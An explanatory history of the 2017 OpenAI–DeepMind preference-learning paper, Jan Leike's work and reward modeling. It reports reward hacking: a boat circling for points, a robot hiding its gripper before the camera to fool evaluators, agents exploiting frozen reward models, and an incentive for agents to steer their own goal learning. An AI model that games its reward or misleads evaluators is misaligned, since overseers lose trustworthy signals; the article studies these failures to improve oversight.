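# The 2017 OpenAI–DeepMind safety collaboration and Jan Leike's early work on preference learning

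## Why did OpenAI and DeepMind work together on safety in 2017, and who took part?

In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepMind in London published a joint method for training an artificial intelligence (AI) agent without writing down its goal. A person watches pairs of clips, each showing one to two seconds of the agent's behaviour, and picks the clip that comes closer to what they want. A neural network called the reward model learns from these choices to predict what the person would approve of, and the agent trains on its predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper that describes the method, has six authors. Jan Leike, the second author, worked at DeepMind and did not join OpenAI until 2021, so his early work on the method was part of DeepMind's contribution.

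### How a reward function goes wrong

The method is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, and takes an action. A rule called the reward function, which alone defines the agent's goal, then gives it a number as its reward.

This works well for board games. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that a short script can check for checkmate or count territory in Go. A computer can therefore score millions of games, however complicated the play is.

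In late 2016, OpenAI researchers were training agents on CoastRunners, a web game about boat racing. Human players take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing performance well enough, and they included the game in an internal benchmark.

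Jack Clark and Amodei described the result in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It never finished the race, but it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

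Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets high reward through behaviour that the people who set the goal did not want. The boat had learned correctly, since its strategy was the best way to get points. Amodei told Wiblin that the example showed how a small change in a reward function can produce a large change in behaviour, and how a person can read the function, think they know what it means, and be wrong.

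An AI system can behave strangely and still do what its makers want. In Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike compared the boat race with a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its match against the champion Lee Sedol. No human would have played that move, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. The boat also did something no person would do, but it wasn't achieving what its makers intended.

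Clark and Amodei had listed imitation learning, in which an agent copies recorded human behaviour, as one possible remedy, because nearly every human player would try to finish the race. Leike objected that a system that copies people cannot be expected to do better than they do. Christiano and colleagues added that nobody can demonstrate the right movements for a robot with many joints and a body very different from a human's.

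### The case against writing goals by hand

Amodei thought programmers could not write adequate reward functions for most everyday goals. Holding a good conversation or working as a personal assistant involves many conditions that depend on context. A programmer who tried to write them all down would take a long time and probably make a mistake, while a short rule would leave out most of what matters. Christiano and colleagues gave simpler examples, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A reward function for either would have to be a formula over a robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what that formula should be.

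For OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the lab's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function to make a simulated robot called Hopper do a backflip. The function multiplies the robot's backward roll by the sum of 1, 0.3 times its height, 0.1 times a measure of how hard its joints are working, and 0.05 times its backward slide. The robot did flip, but the researchers found the result much less elegant than the backflip they got from human choices between clips. In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (2021), the writer Brian Christian told Wiblin that such a task suits human judgement because hardly anyone can describe a backflip in terms of torques and momentum, but everyone recognises one on sight.

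Human judgement has its own difficulty, which is cost. RL systems of the time needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no one can sit and score all of it. Amodei and Christiano had already worked on this before either was at OpenAI full-time. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended. They illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

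- It might knock over a vase because that is the faster way to clean (negative side effects).
- It might switch off its own vision so as to see no mess (reward hacking).
- Its owners might have too little time to check its work properly (scalable oversight).
- It might try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration).
- It might carry habits learned in an office onto a factory floor (distributional shift).

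Chris Olah announced the paper for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), where he wrote that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The authors wanted problems that people could run experiments on.

Amodei and colleagues' discussion of scalable oversight comes close to a plan for the 2017 project. The best measure of a cleaning robot's work might be how happy its user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so designers rely on signs that are easier to check, such as visible dirt, which the robot may find ways to game. They proposed studying agents that see their real reward on only a small fraction of steps. One approach was to train a model to predict the reward and use its estimates on the other steps. Another was to let the agent ask for the reward when it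 would learn the most from it. As a toy test, they suggested Atari games with only a small number of direct reward signals.

They also saw that an agent can hack a learned reward function if the function gives absurdly high values to some unusual situation, and that a designer who freezes the function before training begins can't correct it later. The 2017 team ran into this problem in its own experiments.

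### The six authors

*Concrete Problems* had no authors from DeepMind. Amodei was then at Google Brain, a separate Google research group, and Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley. Amodei moved to OpenAI around July 2016. A year later he told Wiblin that the lab was a nonprofit of about 55 people and that its safety team was himself and Christiano, with a third member due within weeks. Amodei had trained as a physicist and had worked at Baidu and Google. According to Filan (2021), Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then went on to alignment research at OpenAI.

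Tom Brown was the third author from OpenAI. The paper gives a personal email address under his name and no affiliation, but a note at the end of DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), places him at OpenAI. Amodei, speaking at the OpenAI office that July, also called him "Tom Brown here".

DeepMind, which Google owned, contributed Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, one of the company's founders.

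Christiano led the research, according to *Paul Christiano*, a biographical page from METR, an AI evaluation organisation he later advised. His own account in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* is consistent with this. Christiano (2023) recalled that he first wrote about the idea in 2015 and took it up as a project when he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered using synthetic labels, where a program answers the comparisons instead of a person, to show that an agent could learn from a practical amount of feedback. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that using real people from the start would be more convincing. If Christiano's dates are right, the project went from start to publication in under six months.

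It is less clear how DeepMind became involved. Christiano's history does not cover this, and neither Amodei nor Leike explained it in their interviews with 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation where Wiblin worked. The paper's acknowledgements thank both labs for "supporting and encouraging this collaboration", which suggests that managers approved of it. No first-hand account settles who first suggested a joint project or how the six divided the work.

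### Leike's route to DeepMind

Before he turned to experiments, Leike studied mathematics and computer science in Freiburg, Germany. Around 2012, while working on software verification, he became interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking, and in how to make it safe. He then did a doctorate at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI.

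AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal RL agent. It predicts what will happen next by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every possible computer program, then searches all available sequences of actions for the one with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because it would have to run infinitely many programs at once, but mathematicians can prove things about it. Leike showed that AIXI is not optimal in any objective sense, because its behaviour depends on an arbitrary choice of reference computer in its definition. He also showed that a variant of AIXI converges on the best possible behaviour given unlimited time.

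Leike told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that he had chosen theory because in 2012 no one could tell what AGI would look like, and he wanted to work on something timeless. Two DeepMind systems changed his mind, first DQN, which learned to play Atari games, and then AlphaGo. Both used deep reinforcement learning (RL), which is RL with large neural networks, and the approach was clearly making progress. His mathematical tools were of little use for studying it. Existing theory implied that combining RL with neural networks should not really work, and researchers could construct examples with only two states in which even a much simpler version failed. Meanwhile, anyone could build on an existing agent and test the result. Looking back, he thought he had made the mistake of getting lost in technical details that mattered for publishing papers but carried over poorly to real systems.

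Leike had only recently turned from theory to experiments when he joined DeepMind. He had spent about six months as a postdoctoral researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and he told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that he had gone there expecting to focus on theory. He came to think that experiments were more valuable and under-explored in AI safety, and that DeepMind was the better place for them. He had also touched on the joint paper's subject in 2016, when he, David Krueger, Owain Evans and John Salvatier wrote a workshop paper on agents that incur a penalty for observing their rewards. Christiano and colleagues cite it for a better way to choose which questions to ask a human than the one they used.

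In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Leike called himself "part of the technical AI safety team" at DeepMind, a group so small when he applied that all three DeepMind founders interviewed him. The interview came out in March 2018, but Wiblin refers in it to the July 2017 conversation with Amodei as a few months old, so Leike was probably describing his position in late 2017. By December 2019 he had a more senior role, leading DeepMind's agent alignment team, one of three teams in its technical AGI safety group. The other two studied the incentives that agents face and analysed how existing agents reach their decisions.

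### What the labs said they were doing

DeepMind published its announcement on 12 June 2017 and OpenAI followed on 13 June. Leike, Martic and Legg said they were working with another lab because safety research needs to be open and collaborative if good practices are to spread widely. They called the paper the "first results" of an ongoing collaboration. They warned that even a slightly wrong goal could lead to undesirable or dangerous behaviour, and presented the method as a way for people with no technical background to teach a system what they wanted.

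OpenAI's researchers made almost the same argument about goals. They saw removing the need for people to write goal functions as one step towards safe AI. They said less about why they had a partner and more about the future. The two organisations planned to keep collaborating on topics that touch on long-term AI safety, but neither announcement committed them to a particular next project.

Part of the motive appears in Amodei's interview that July. He saw OpenAI and DeepMind as unusually alike because both concentrated on RL and had safety teams, and he said that his own team spent some of its time on how to get AI organisations to cooperate. Wiblin wrote in his summary of the interview that the labs were cooperating closely to share safety research and avoid a race to deploy technology before anyone had shown it to be safe. Staffing may also have mattered, though neither lab mentioned it.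 OpenAI's safety team had two people and DeepMind's had not many more, so a joint paper brought together a good part of the people working on the subject at the two labs.

Leike told Wiblin and Harris that the collaboration had only just started and that follow-up work was under way. He hoped for more joint projects and wanted to see the two labs "working more closely together" overall.

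## How did the 2017 system learn a goal from human choices, and how well did it work?

The reward model gives the agent a number for each step, and a second neural network, the policy, picks the agent's actions. Both start out random, so at first the agent flails and the numbers mean nothing. Christiano and colleagues train the two networks together through three processes that run at the same time:

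1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard RL algorithm adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person, who compares them.
3. A training procedure refits the reward model to the person's answers so far.

These processes run at the same time. The agent keeps practising on the current reward model while the person watches clips, and each batch of answers changes the agent's goal. Many RL algorithms work poorly when the goal changes, so the team chose two that tolerate it, advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari video games and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for simulated robots. They kept the usual settings for both, except that they adjusted TRPO's bonus for trying varied actions.

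The person saw two clips side by side and pressed a key for left, right, tie or can't tell. Contractors did most of this work, taking an average of three to five seconds per pair. They knew what the task was, and written instructions told them to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it. For the simulated robot Hopper, they were to favor movement to the right and use height to break ties. For Atari, they had to play the game for five minutes before judging any clips. The agent had none of this information and learned about the goal only from their choices.

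### From choices to rewards

An RL agent needs a number at every step, and a choice between two clips doesn't supply one. Christiano and colleagues get from one to the other with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into scores. They add up the predicted rewards over each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that a person will prefer the first clip is:

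P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Chess ratings work in much the same way, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Suppose the first clip has a total predicted reward of 2 and the second has 1. Then P₁ is e² / (e² + e¹), or 73 percent. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same answer, because only the gap matters. The comparisons therefore can't determine the overall level of the rewards, and the team rescaled the rewards to a standard average and spread before the agent used them.

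People also sometimes choose the wrong clip when the other is plainly better. Christiano and colleagues allow for this by assuming that 10 percent of answers are coin flips. In the example, this lowers the probability from 73 percent to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 71 percent.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the person's actual answers as probable as possible. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the comparisons:

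loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln P₂]

Here P₂ is 1 − P₁, and μ₁ and μ₂ record the answer. They are 1 and 0 if the person chose the first clip, 0 and 1 for the second, and ½ each for a tie. With the 71 percent prediction, each possible answer has this effect:

| Person's answer | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| First clip is better | −ln 0.708 | 0.35 |
| Second clip is better | −ln 0.292 | 1.23 |
| Tie | average of the two | 0.79 |
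| Can't tell | the system discards the comparison | none |

If the person picks the second clip, the loss is high, and training raises that clip's total and lowers the other's. If the person rates the clips as equal, training moves the totals closer together. The person never indicates which moment in a clip led to the choice, so the network has to learn features that explain many choices, such as a robot staying upright.

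The 10 percent allowance matters most when the gap between the totals is large. With a gap of 10, the plain formula gives the clip with the lower total about 1 chance in 22,000 of being chosen. If a person chose it by mistake, that answer would produce a loss of 10 and could greatly distort the reward model. With the allowance, neither clip's probability can fall below 5 percent, so the loss from a single answer can't exceed 3.

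### Choosing which clips to show

The team trained three reward models instead of one and averaged their normalised outputs. Each model learned from its own random resample of the comparisons. The team also held back about 37 percent of the data from each model to check for overfitting, where a network memorises its examples without learning anything that applies to new ones.

The system also used the three models to choose which pairs to show the person. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict the person's choice, and showed the pairs on which the predictions differed most. This was meant to use human time where the system was least certain, but on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues called the rule a "crude approximation" and thought a better one would estimate how useful each answer would be to the agent.

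Earlier work had also found that the benefit of choosing questions carefully depends on the task. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's 2012 paper, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, tested two ways of choosing them. On mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a steep hill, 50 questions from the more selective method worked as well as over 500 random ones. On a bicycle-balancing task, careful choice made hardly any difference.

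The timing of the questions also involved a trade-off, because the agent needs a passable reward model from the start but also needs fresh judgements as its behaviour changes. Before training began, the team collected a quarter of all comparisons for the robots, and 500 for Atari, using behaviour from a random policy. They continued asking questions during training, at a falling rate.

### Tests on robots and Atari games

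To test the method, the team took tasks that already had a reward function and hid the reward from the agent. They also had to remove other clues from the environments. Atari games display the score, so the team covered it with a black box. Some robot tasks normally end when the robot falls over, which hints that falling is bad, so the team made every episode the same length.

The researchers compared human feedback with ordinary RL on the true reward, and with error-free synthetic labels based on that reward. The performance gap between ordinary RL and synthetic labels shows how much is lost by learning from comparisons, while the gap between synthetic and human labels shows how much is lost to human error and inconsistency.

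The eight robotics tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, included balancing a pendulum, reaching for a dot with an arm, and making robots of various shapes run or swim. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary RL on all eight, though training was less stable. Human labels were usually only slightly less effective than synthetic ones, and at worst half as efficient. They were clearly better on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot. Contractors were asked to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided learning better than the similar bonus in the hand-written reward.

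The results from human feedback are weaker evidence than the others. Each comes from a single run, while the curves for synthetic labels and ordinary RL average five runs. On two of the eight tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the paper's authors gave the feedback because time was short, so those two results are little evidence of how non-experts would do.

Surprisingly, agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a reward, so the agent had something to learn from sooner. An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, argued that the labels should do strictly worse because they came from the true reward, but one reward can be easier to learn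 from than another with the same goal. The team didn't test its explanation, and Christiano and colleagues conceded in the conference version that the scale of the rewards or their exploration bonus might be responsible.

Atari was harder. The team tested seven games, using 5,500 human comparisons for each. The results with human feedback again came from single runs, while the baselines were averages of three. Agents trained on synthetic labels matched or came close to ordinary RL on BeamRider and Pong with only 3,300 comparisons. They approached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Q\*bert. On Space Invaders and Breakout they never reached it, although they improved a good deal.

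Human labels mostly did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. They often did only about as well as a set of synthetic labels 40 percent smaller. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the shortfall came from labeling errors, differing standards among contractors, and uneven labeling rates, which concentrated the labels in a few kinds of situation.

The clear failure was Q\*bert, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks. With human labels, the agent never learned to beat the first level. The authors thought that short clips of the game might be too confusing for people to judge. The synthetic results support this, because the agent did eventually learn to play well when a program labelled such clips by adding up their true reward.

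Human feedback did best on Enduro, a driving game in which the player must overtake other cars. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes anything, so ordinary RL has little to learn from. Contractors rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the resulting agent beat the A2C baseline.

DeepMind's announcement described two of these results more strongly than the paper did. Leike and colleagues wrote that human feedback achieved "superhuman results" on Enduro. The paper compares that agent with other algorithms, not with people, and reports that it performed about as well as DQN, DeepMind's earlier Atari system. Leike and colleagues also wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Q\*bert and Breakout. That is fair for Q\*bert with human labels, but the paper reports scores of 20 on Breakout, or 50 with enough labels. Those scores are for synthetic labels,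 though, and the announcement may have been referring to the run with human labels. A day later, OpenAI listed Breakout among the games in which agents had learned from human feedback to anticipate rewards.

### Goals that had no score

The method was meant for tasks with no reward function to hide. Christiano and colleagues demonstrated three, with the authors themselves as judges:

- Hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time and then repeating the move. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, while the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience.
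- Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward standing on one leg, from 800 comparisons in under an hour.
- A car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, from about 1,300 comparisons. It kept almost exactly even for much of the time, but changes in the background scenery confused it.

No score exists for any of these, so the evidence is video, and the people who judged the clips also designed the system. The Enduro result has some outside support, because Matthew Rahtz, a programmer who independently reproduced the method, also used human preferences to train an agent to stay alongside other cars. With *Gathering human feedback*, OpenAI released its own open-source version, which included a web app for comparing clips.

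### What happened when parts were missing

The team also removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. On the robot tasks, the system did much worse with comparisons of single frames than with the same number of comparisons of clips. People needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, so cutting clips below one or two seconds saved them little time.

Comparisons also worked much better on these tasks than training the reward model on exact scores for each clip. The scores are hard to predict because the size of the rewards varies widely, whereas with comparisons the model only has to predict which of two clips is better. In Atari, where the researchers had already reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better. The team used comparisons mainly because people found it easier to be consistent about which clip was better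 than about how good each one was.

The most important test removed online feedback, the judgements that keep arriving while the agent learns. In Pong, when the reward model had learned only from early comparisons, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the rallies went on and on.

Leike and colleagues explained this as reward hacking, the weakness in learned rewards that *Concrete Problems* had predicted. After the feedback stops, the agent keeps reaching situations that no one has judged, and the reward model sometimes overrates them. The Atari tests of this kind used synthetic labels, which contain no mistakes, so careless judging can't account for the rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally have to give feedback throughout training. DeepMind later examined frozen reward models in more detail.

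Continued feedback doesn't help when the behaviour fools the person. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its gripper in front of the camera, where it blocked the view and looked as if it had taken hold. The evaluators approved, and the reward model correctly learned what they approved of. The researchers fixed this case by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth. That worked because they had noticed the problem and knew what information the evaluators lacked. OpenAI acknowledged that the system is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what correct behaviour looks like.

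### What was new, and what it cost

The basic idea was several years old. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, presented TAMER, a framework in which a trainer watches an agent live and signals approval or disapproval. A model learns to predict these signals, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. The agent doesn't add up the approval it expects in the future, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer had already considered the long-term effects.

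In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) used comparisons instead. Their agent demonstrates a complete attempt at a task, and an expert ranks it against the best attempt so far. The system scores each attempt by a weighted sum of the time spent in different kinds of situation, and learns the weights from the rankings. A couple of dozen rankings were enough for mountain car and a simulated cancer treatment. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) added a model of the user's mistakes. They assumed that users make mistakes only when two attempts are close in quality, and tried the method on Nao, a small humanoid robot.

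Wilson and colleagues had already used pairs of short clips instead of whole attempts, but a program chose between them, and both clips had to start from the same situation. The 2017 system had people choose and let the clips start from different situations.

Christiano and colleagues said that they followed the same basic approach as Akrour's group, and that their key contribution was to scale it up to deep RL. The earlier systems relied on hand-chosen features in simpler settings, while the 2017 agents controlled robots with dozens of degrees of freedom or learned from the pixels of a game. Using short clips helped keep the human time manageable. Christiano's group estimated that it collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group for less than ten times the human time.

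The NeurIPS reviewers disagreed about the value of the work. One called it a trivial extension of existing methods, and another found it "rather incremental". A third recommended acceptance and expected it to get a lot of attention. The criticism is reasonable if a contribution has to be a new algorithm. But the practical obstacle was the amount of human feedback required, and no one had shown that a manageable amount could train agents of this size.

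Christiano and colleagues wrote on the conference's page for the paper that people had to review about 0.1 percent of the agent's behaviour. In the first public version, they gave the figure as less than 1 percent, which is safer. The 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips used in Atari contain 275,000 steps, about half a percent of the 50 million in a training run. The 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips used for the backflip total 45 minutes, about 1 percent of the 70 hours.

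The online version of the paper also includes a cost estimate for one Atari agent. Training took about a day on a rented machine and cost roughly $25. Five thousand human comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Human feedback therefore cost about as much as computing, and the authors concluded that reducing the amount of feedback further would bring diminishing returns. Christiano recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human evaluations.

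## What did Leike and DeepMind do next with learned rewards?

In November 2018 the two labs published a second joint paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, by Borja Ibarz, Leike, Tobias Pohlen and Legg at DeepMind, and Geoffrey Irving and Amodei at OpenAI. It aimed to fix two weaknesses of the 2017 method. An agent that starts by acting at random may never reach the interesting parts of a game, so the person sees little worth comparing. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues also estimated that comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human work.

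### Starting from human play

The new agent began by imitating recordings of an expert game tester. It then improved through preference comparisons, using nearly the same formula and reward model as in 2017. The team dropped the earlier rule for choosing informative clips because it did no better than random choice and slowed the reward model's updates.

They tested agents on nine Atari games. Six came from the 2017 paper, and the team added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because an agent has to explore a lot in them before it scores. Each agent received between 1,133 and 6,800 comparisons. Most runs used synthetic labels, and a smaller set used labels from contractors.

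With only about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The demonstrations mattered most in games where exploration was hard. Without them, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Private Eye was also the one game where comparisons made an agent that had started by imitating perform much worse. Comparisons helped in that game only when the system added automatic ones that ranked the tester's play above the agent's early attempts.

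The agents did better than the tester in Pong and Enduro, which the paper called superhuman, but the tester played both games poorly. The tester lost at Pong by eight points on average, and played Enduro so badly that the demonstrations held the agent back.

Human labels beat synthetic ones only in BeamRider. They were about as good in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Between 5 and 10 percent of the human answers were mistakes, and the contractors also had their own ideas about good play. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive.

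### The frozen reward model

The team also tested what happens when feedback stops by freezing the reward model from the best run of each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed.

Leike described the Hero case to the Future of Life Institute. The player gets points for shooting spiders with a laser. The agent learned to stand very close to a spider, start shooting and then turn around, so that the shot went the other way. The reward model predicted a hit and gave the reward, but the spider survived and the agent could repeat this. Ibarz and colleagues noted that the learned rewards were less accurate over short stretches of play than over long ones, which an agent can exploit in games where timing matters.

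A person who is still giving feedback can see the trick and mark it as bad. The team found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, although online training also had periods when the score fell while the predicted reward rose. This is good evidence for online feedback in Atari, where a viewer can see whether the spider died.

### The reward modeling agenda

In the same month, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the idea into a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Five of the six authors worked at DeepMind, and the sixth, David Krueger, was an intern there from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. None was from OpenAI, though they thanked Amodei, Christiano and Irving for detailed feedback.

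Leike and his DeepMind colleagues asked how to create agents that behave as their user intends. Their proposal, reward modeling, keeps the 2017 method's learned reward function but also allows other kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations or examples of a finished task. They considered only one agent and one user, and left out whose preferences should count. They also warned that they were offering a set of questions to find out whether reward modeling could achieve alignment, not a plan that would achieve it if carried out.

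The programme depends on two assumptions:

- A system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. Most people manage to learn what others want, and neural networks have learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from enough labelled examples.
- For many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. If so, a user can train an agent to do things that the user can't do.

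The authors also argued that a suitable reward function must exist. If some behaviour would satisfy the user, a function that rewards only such behaviour will work. They conceded that this doesn't show a network could learn the function from a realistic amount of data.

Vika (2018) announced the paper on the forum LessWrong in *New safety research agenda*. In the comments, Wei Dai objected that people judge well only in fairly familiar conditions, and that a very intelligent AI might change a user's surroundings until their judgement fails. Leike agreed that this was important but put it outside the paper's scope, because he thought aligning one agent with one user was the hardest technical part. Wei Dai replied that the problem can't be separated in this way, since most people wouldn't call an agent aligned with a user if it acted on the user's judgements in situations where those judgements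 make no sense. That seems right, and the problem arises even with a single user.

Leike and colleagues listed five challenges of their own:

1. The user may not be able to afford enough feedback. One idea was to use existing films, and the authors estimated that annotating 500,000 hours of them would cost about $50 million.
2. The reward model may be wrong about situations unlike the ones that the user has judged.
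3. The agent may hack the reward. It could exploit errors in the reward model, or tamper with the feedback, the code or the computer memory that holds the reward.
4. Some outcomes are unacceptable even once, such as a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient. The agent has to learn about these without trying them.
5. The agent may behave badly even with a correct reward function, for instance because it explores too little. The authors called this the reward-result gap.

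They thought exploitable errors in the reward model were "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". Online feedback was the remedy with the most experimental support, but Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) later pointed out in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that an agent learning its goal while pursuing it may gain by influencing what it learns.

Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can get the easier goal by asking the mother. An agent can't pick its goal this way if the learned goal depends only on facts about its environment, and they gave a method for making any learning process work like that. They support this with proofs and small simulated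 worlds. Their results identify an incentive that a planning agent could have, but don't show that the Atari agents manipulated anyone.

### Recursive reward modeling

Reward modeling needs a user who can judge the result. Users could judge the backflip, but even an expert couldn't tell from the complete plans for a complex computer chip whether the design is good. Leike and his colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modeling, which uses agents from earlier rounds of reward modeling to help the user judge a more capable agent.

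Leike explained to the Future of Life Institute how this might work for an agent that designs chips:

1. The user decides what matters in a chip, such as how many calculations it does per second and how it copes with heat.
2. For each of these, the user sets up a job for a helper agent. One helper might write a report on the chip's thermal properties, and another might predict its benchmark results.
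3. If the user can't judge a helper's report, they break that job down in the same way, and continue until they reach jobs that they can judge directly.
4. The user trains the lowest helpers first. These then help the user to judge and train the helpers one level up.
5. At the top, the user combines the reports into a judgement of the chip design. A reward model learns to predict what the whole tree of people and helpers would conclude, and the chip-designing agent trains on those predictions.

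Each helper's job should be easier than the one above it, because it covers only one aspect of the evaluation. In his talk *Scalable agent alignment*, Leike (2019) gave another example, evaluating a research paper through separate checks of its writing, novelty, experiments and proofs.

Someone has to break the evaluation down into a list of things to check. If the list leaves out an aspect of the task, the agent may do anything with that aspect. Leike expected human experts to write the breakdowns at first, and guessed that three to five levels would cover many tasks. For harder tasks, agents might eventually propose the breakdowns and people would judge them, but he considered this very far off.

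In December 2019, Leike said the scheme was still "basically only in the idea stage". A good test needs a task that is too hard for a person to judge directly but easy enough for existing agents to learn, and few tasks are both. He suggested an artificial one, in which a weak chess player has to recognise checkmate while a helper colours the squares under threat. It would show how well training works despite judging errors, but he thought simpler experiments could show that too.

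Leike and colleagues described their method as a version of Christiano's iterated amplification, which makes an agent more capable, usually by splitting a task among copies of it, then trains a new agent to match the result, and repeats. Christiano agreed in the discussion under Vika's post, but his understanding was that DeepMind had arrived at the idea mostly independently.

### Is judging easier than doing?

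Much of this depends on the assumption that judging is easier than doing. Leike and his coauthors supported it with an analogy to complexity theory that Irving and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2018. A problem is in the class P if a program can solve it quickly, meaning the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution quickly. One problem in NP is finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. No known method is fast in all cases, but checking a given route is easy.

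In reward modeling, the agent proposes a solution and the user checks it. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find.

Adding a helper makes harder problems possible. In Leike's version, an agent proposes a plan x, a helper looks for its biggest weakness y, and the user decides whether the plan is still acceptable. If φ(x, y) means that the user accepts the plan despite the weakness, the planning agent is trying to make this statement true:

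∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

In words, there is a plan x such that, for every weakness y the helper raises, the user would still accept x. Each further level of helpers adds another switch between "there is" and "for every". Almost any formal statement that mathematicians care about needs only finitely many of these switches, so the authors thought the method might cover a very wide range of tasks.

The analogy makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it. Whether P equals NP is still an open question. Even a proof that they differ would only mean that some problems are harder to solve than to check, and chip design with a human judge might not be one of them. Christiano also called the analogy loose, because a trained agent doesn't find the best action at each step.

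Leike and colleagues acknowledged that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging a bare answer can be as hard as working it out. They argued that judging becomes easier if the user also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation usually takes less work than producing one. But this helps only if the user can tell a sound explanation from a merely persuasive one.

### Leike's answers to the objections

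In the 2019 interview, Leike said that whether the scheme could work depended on two questions. One was how well ordinary reward modeling works, because a tree of helpers can't succeed if its parts fail. He was confident on this question. His team was training agents to follow written instructions in 3D environments much harder than Atari, and reward modeling had worked for every problem they had tried.

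The other question was whether errors accumulate. People make mistakes when they train the lowest helpers, so those helpers give slightly wrong information to the level above, which passes errors further up. Suppose each level is right 95 percent of the time and any mistake spoils the final judgement. With five levels, the judgement would be right only about 77 percent of the time. The 2018 paper suggested that groups of agents, or agents that look for each other's mistakes, might keep errors from growing. Leike admitted that his team had not done much work on this.

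He also accepted that the method is probably a poor fit for tasks such as moral philosophy. A user could judge whether a book on ethics is novel, interesting and intuitively sensible. But to reward real progress, the user would need to know whether the book had changed their values in the right direction, and Leike didn't know how anyone could evaluate that. The helpers can't assist with such a task unless people can reliably make the judgements at the bottom of the tree.

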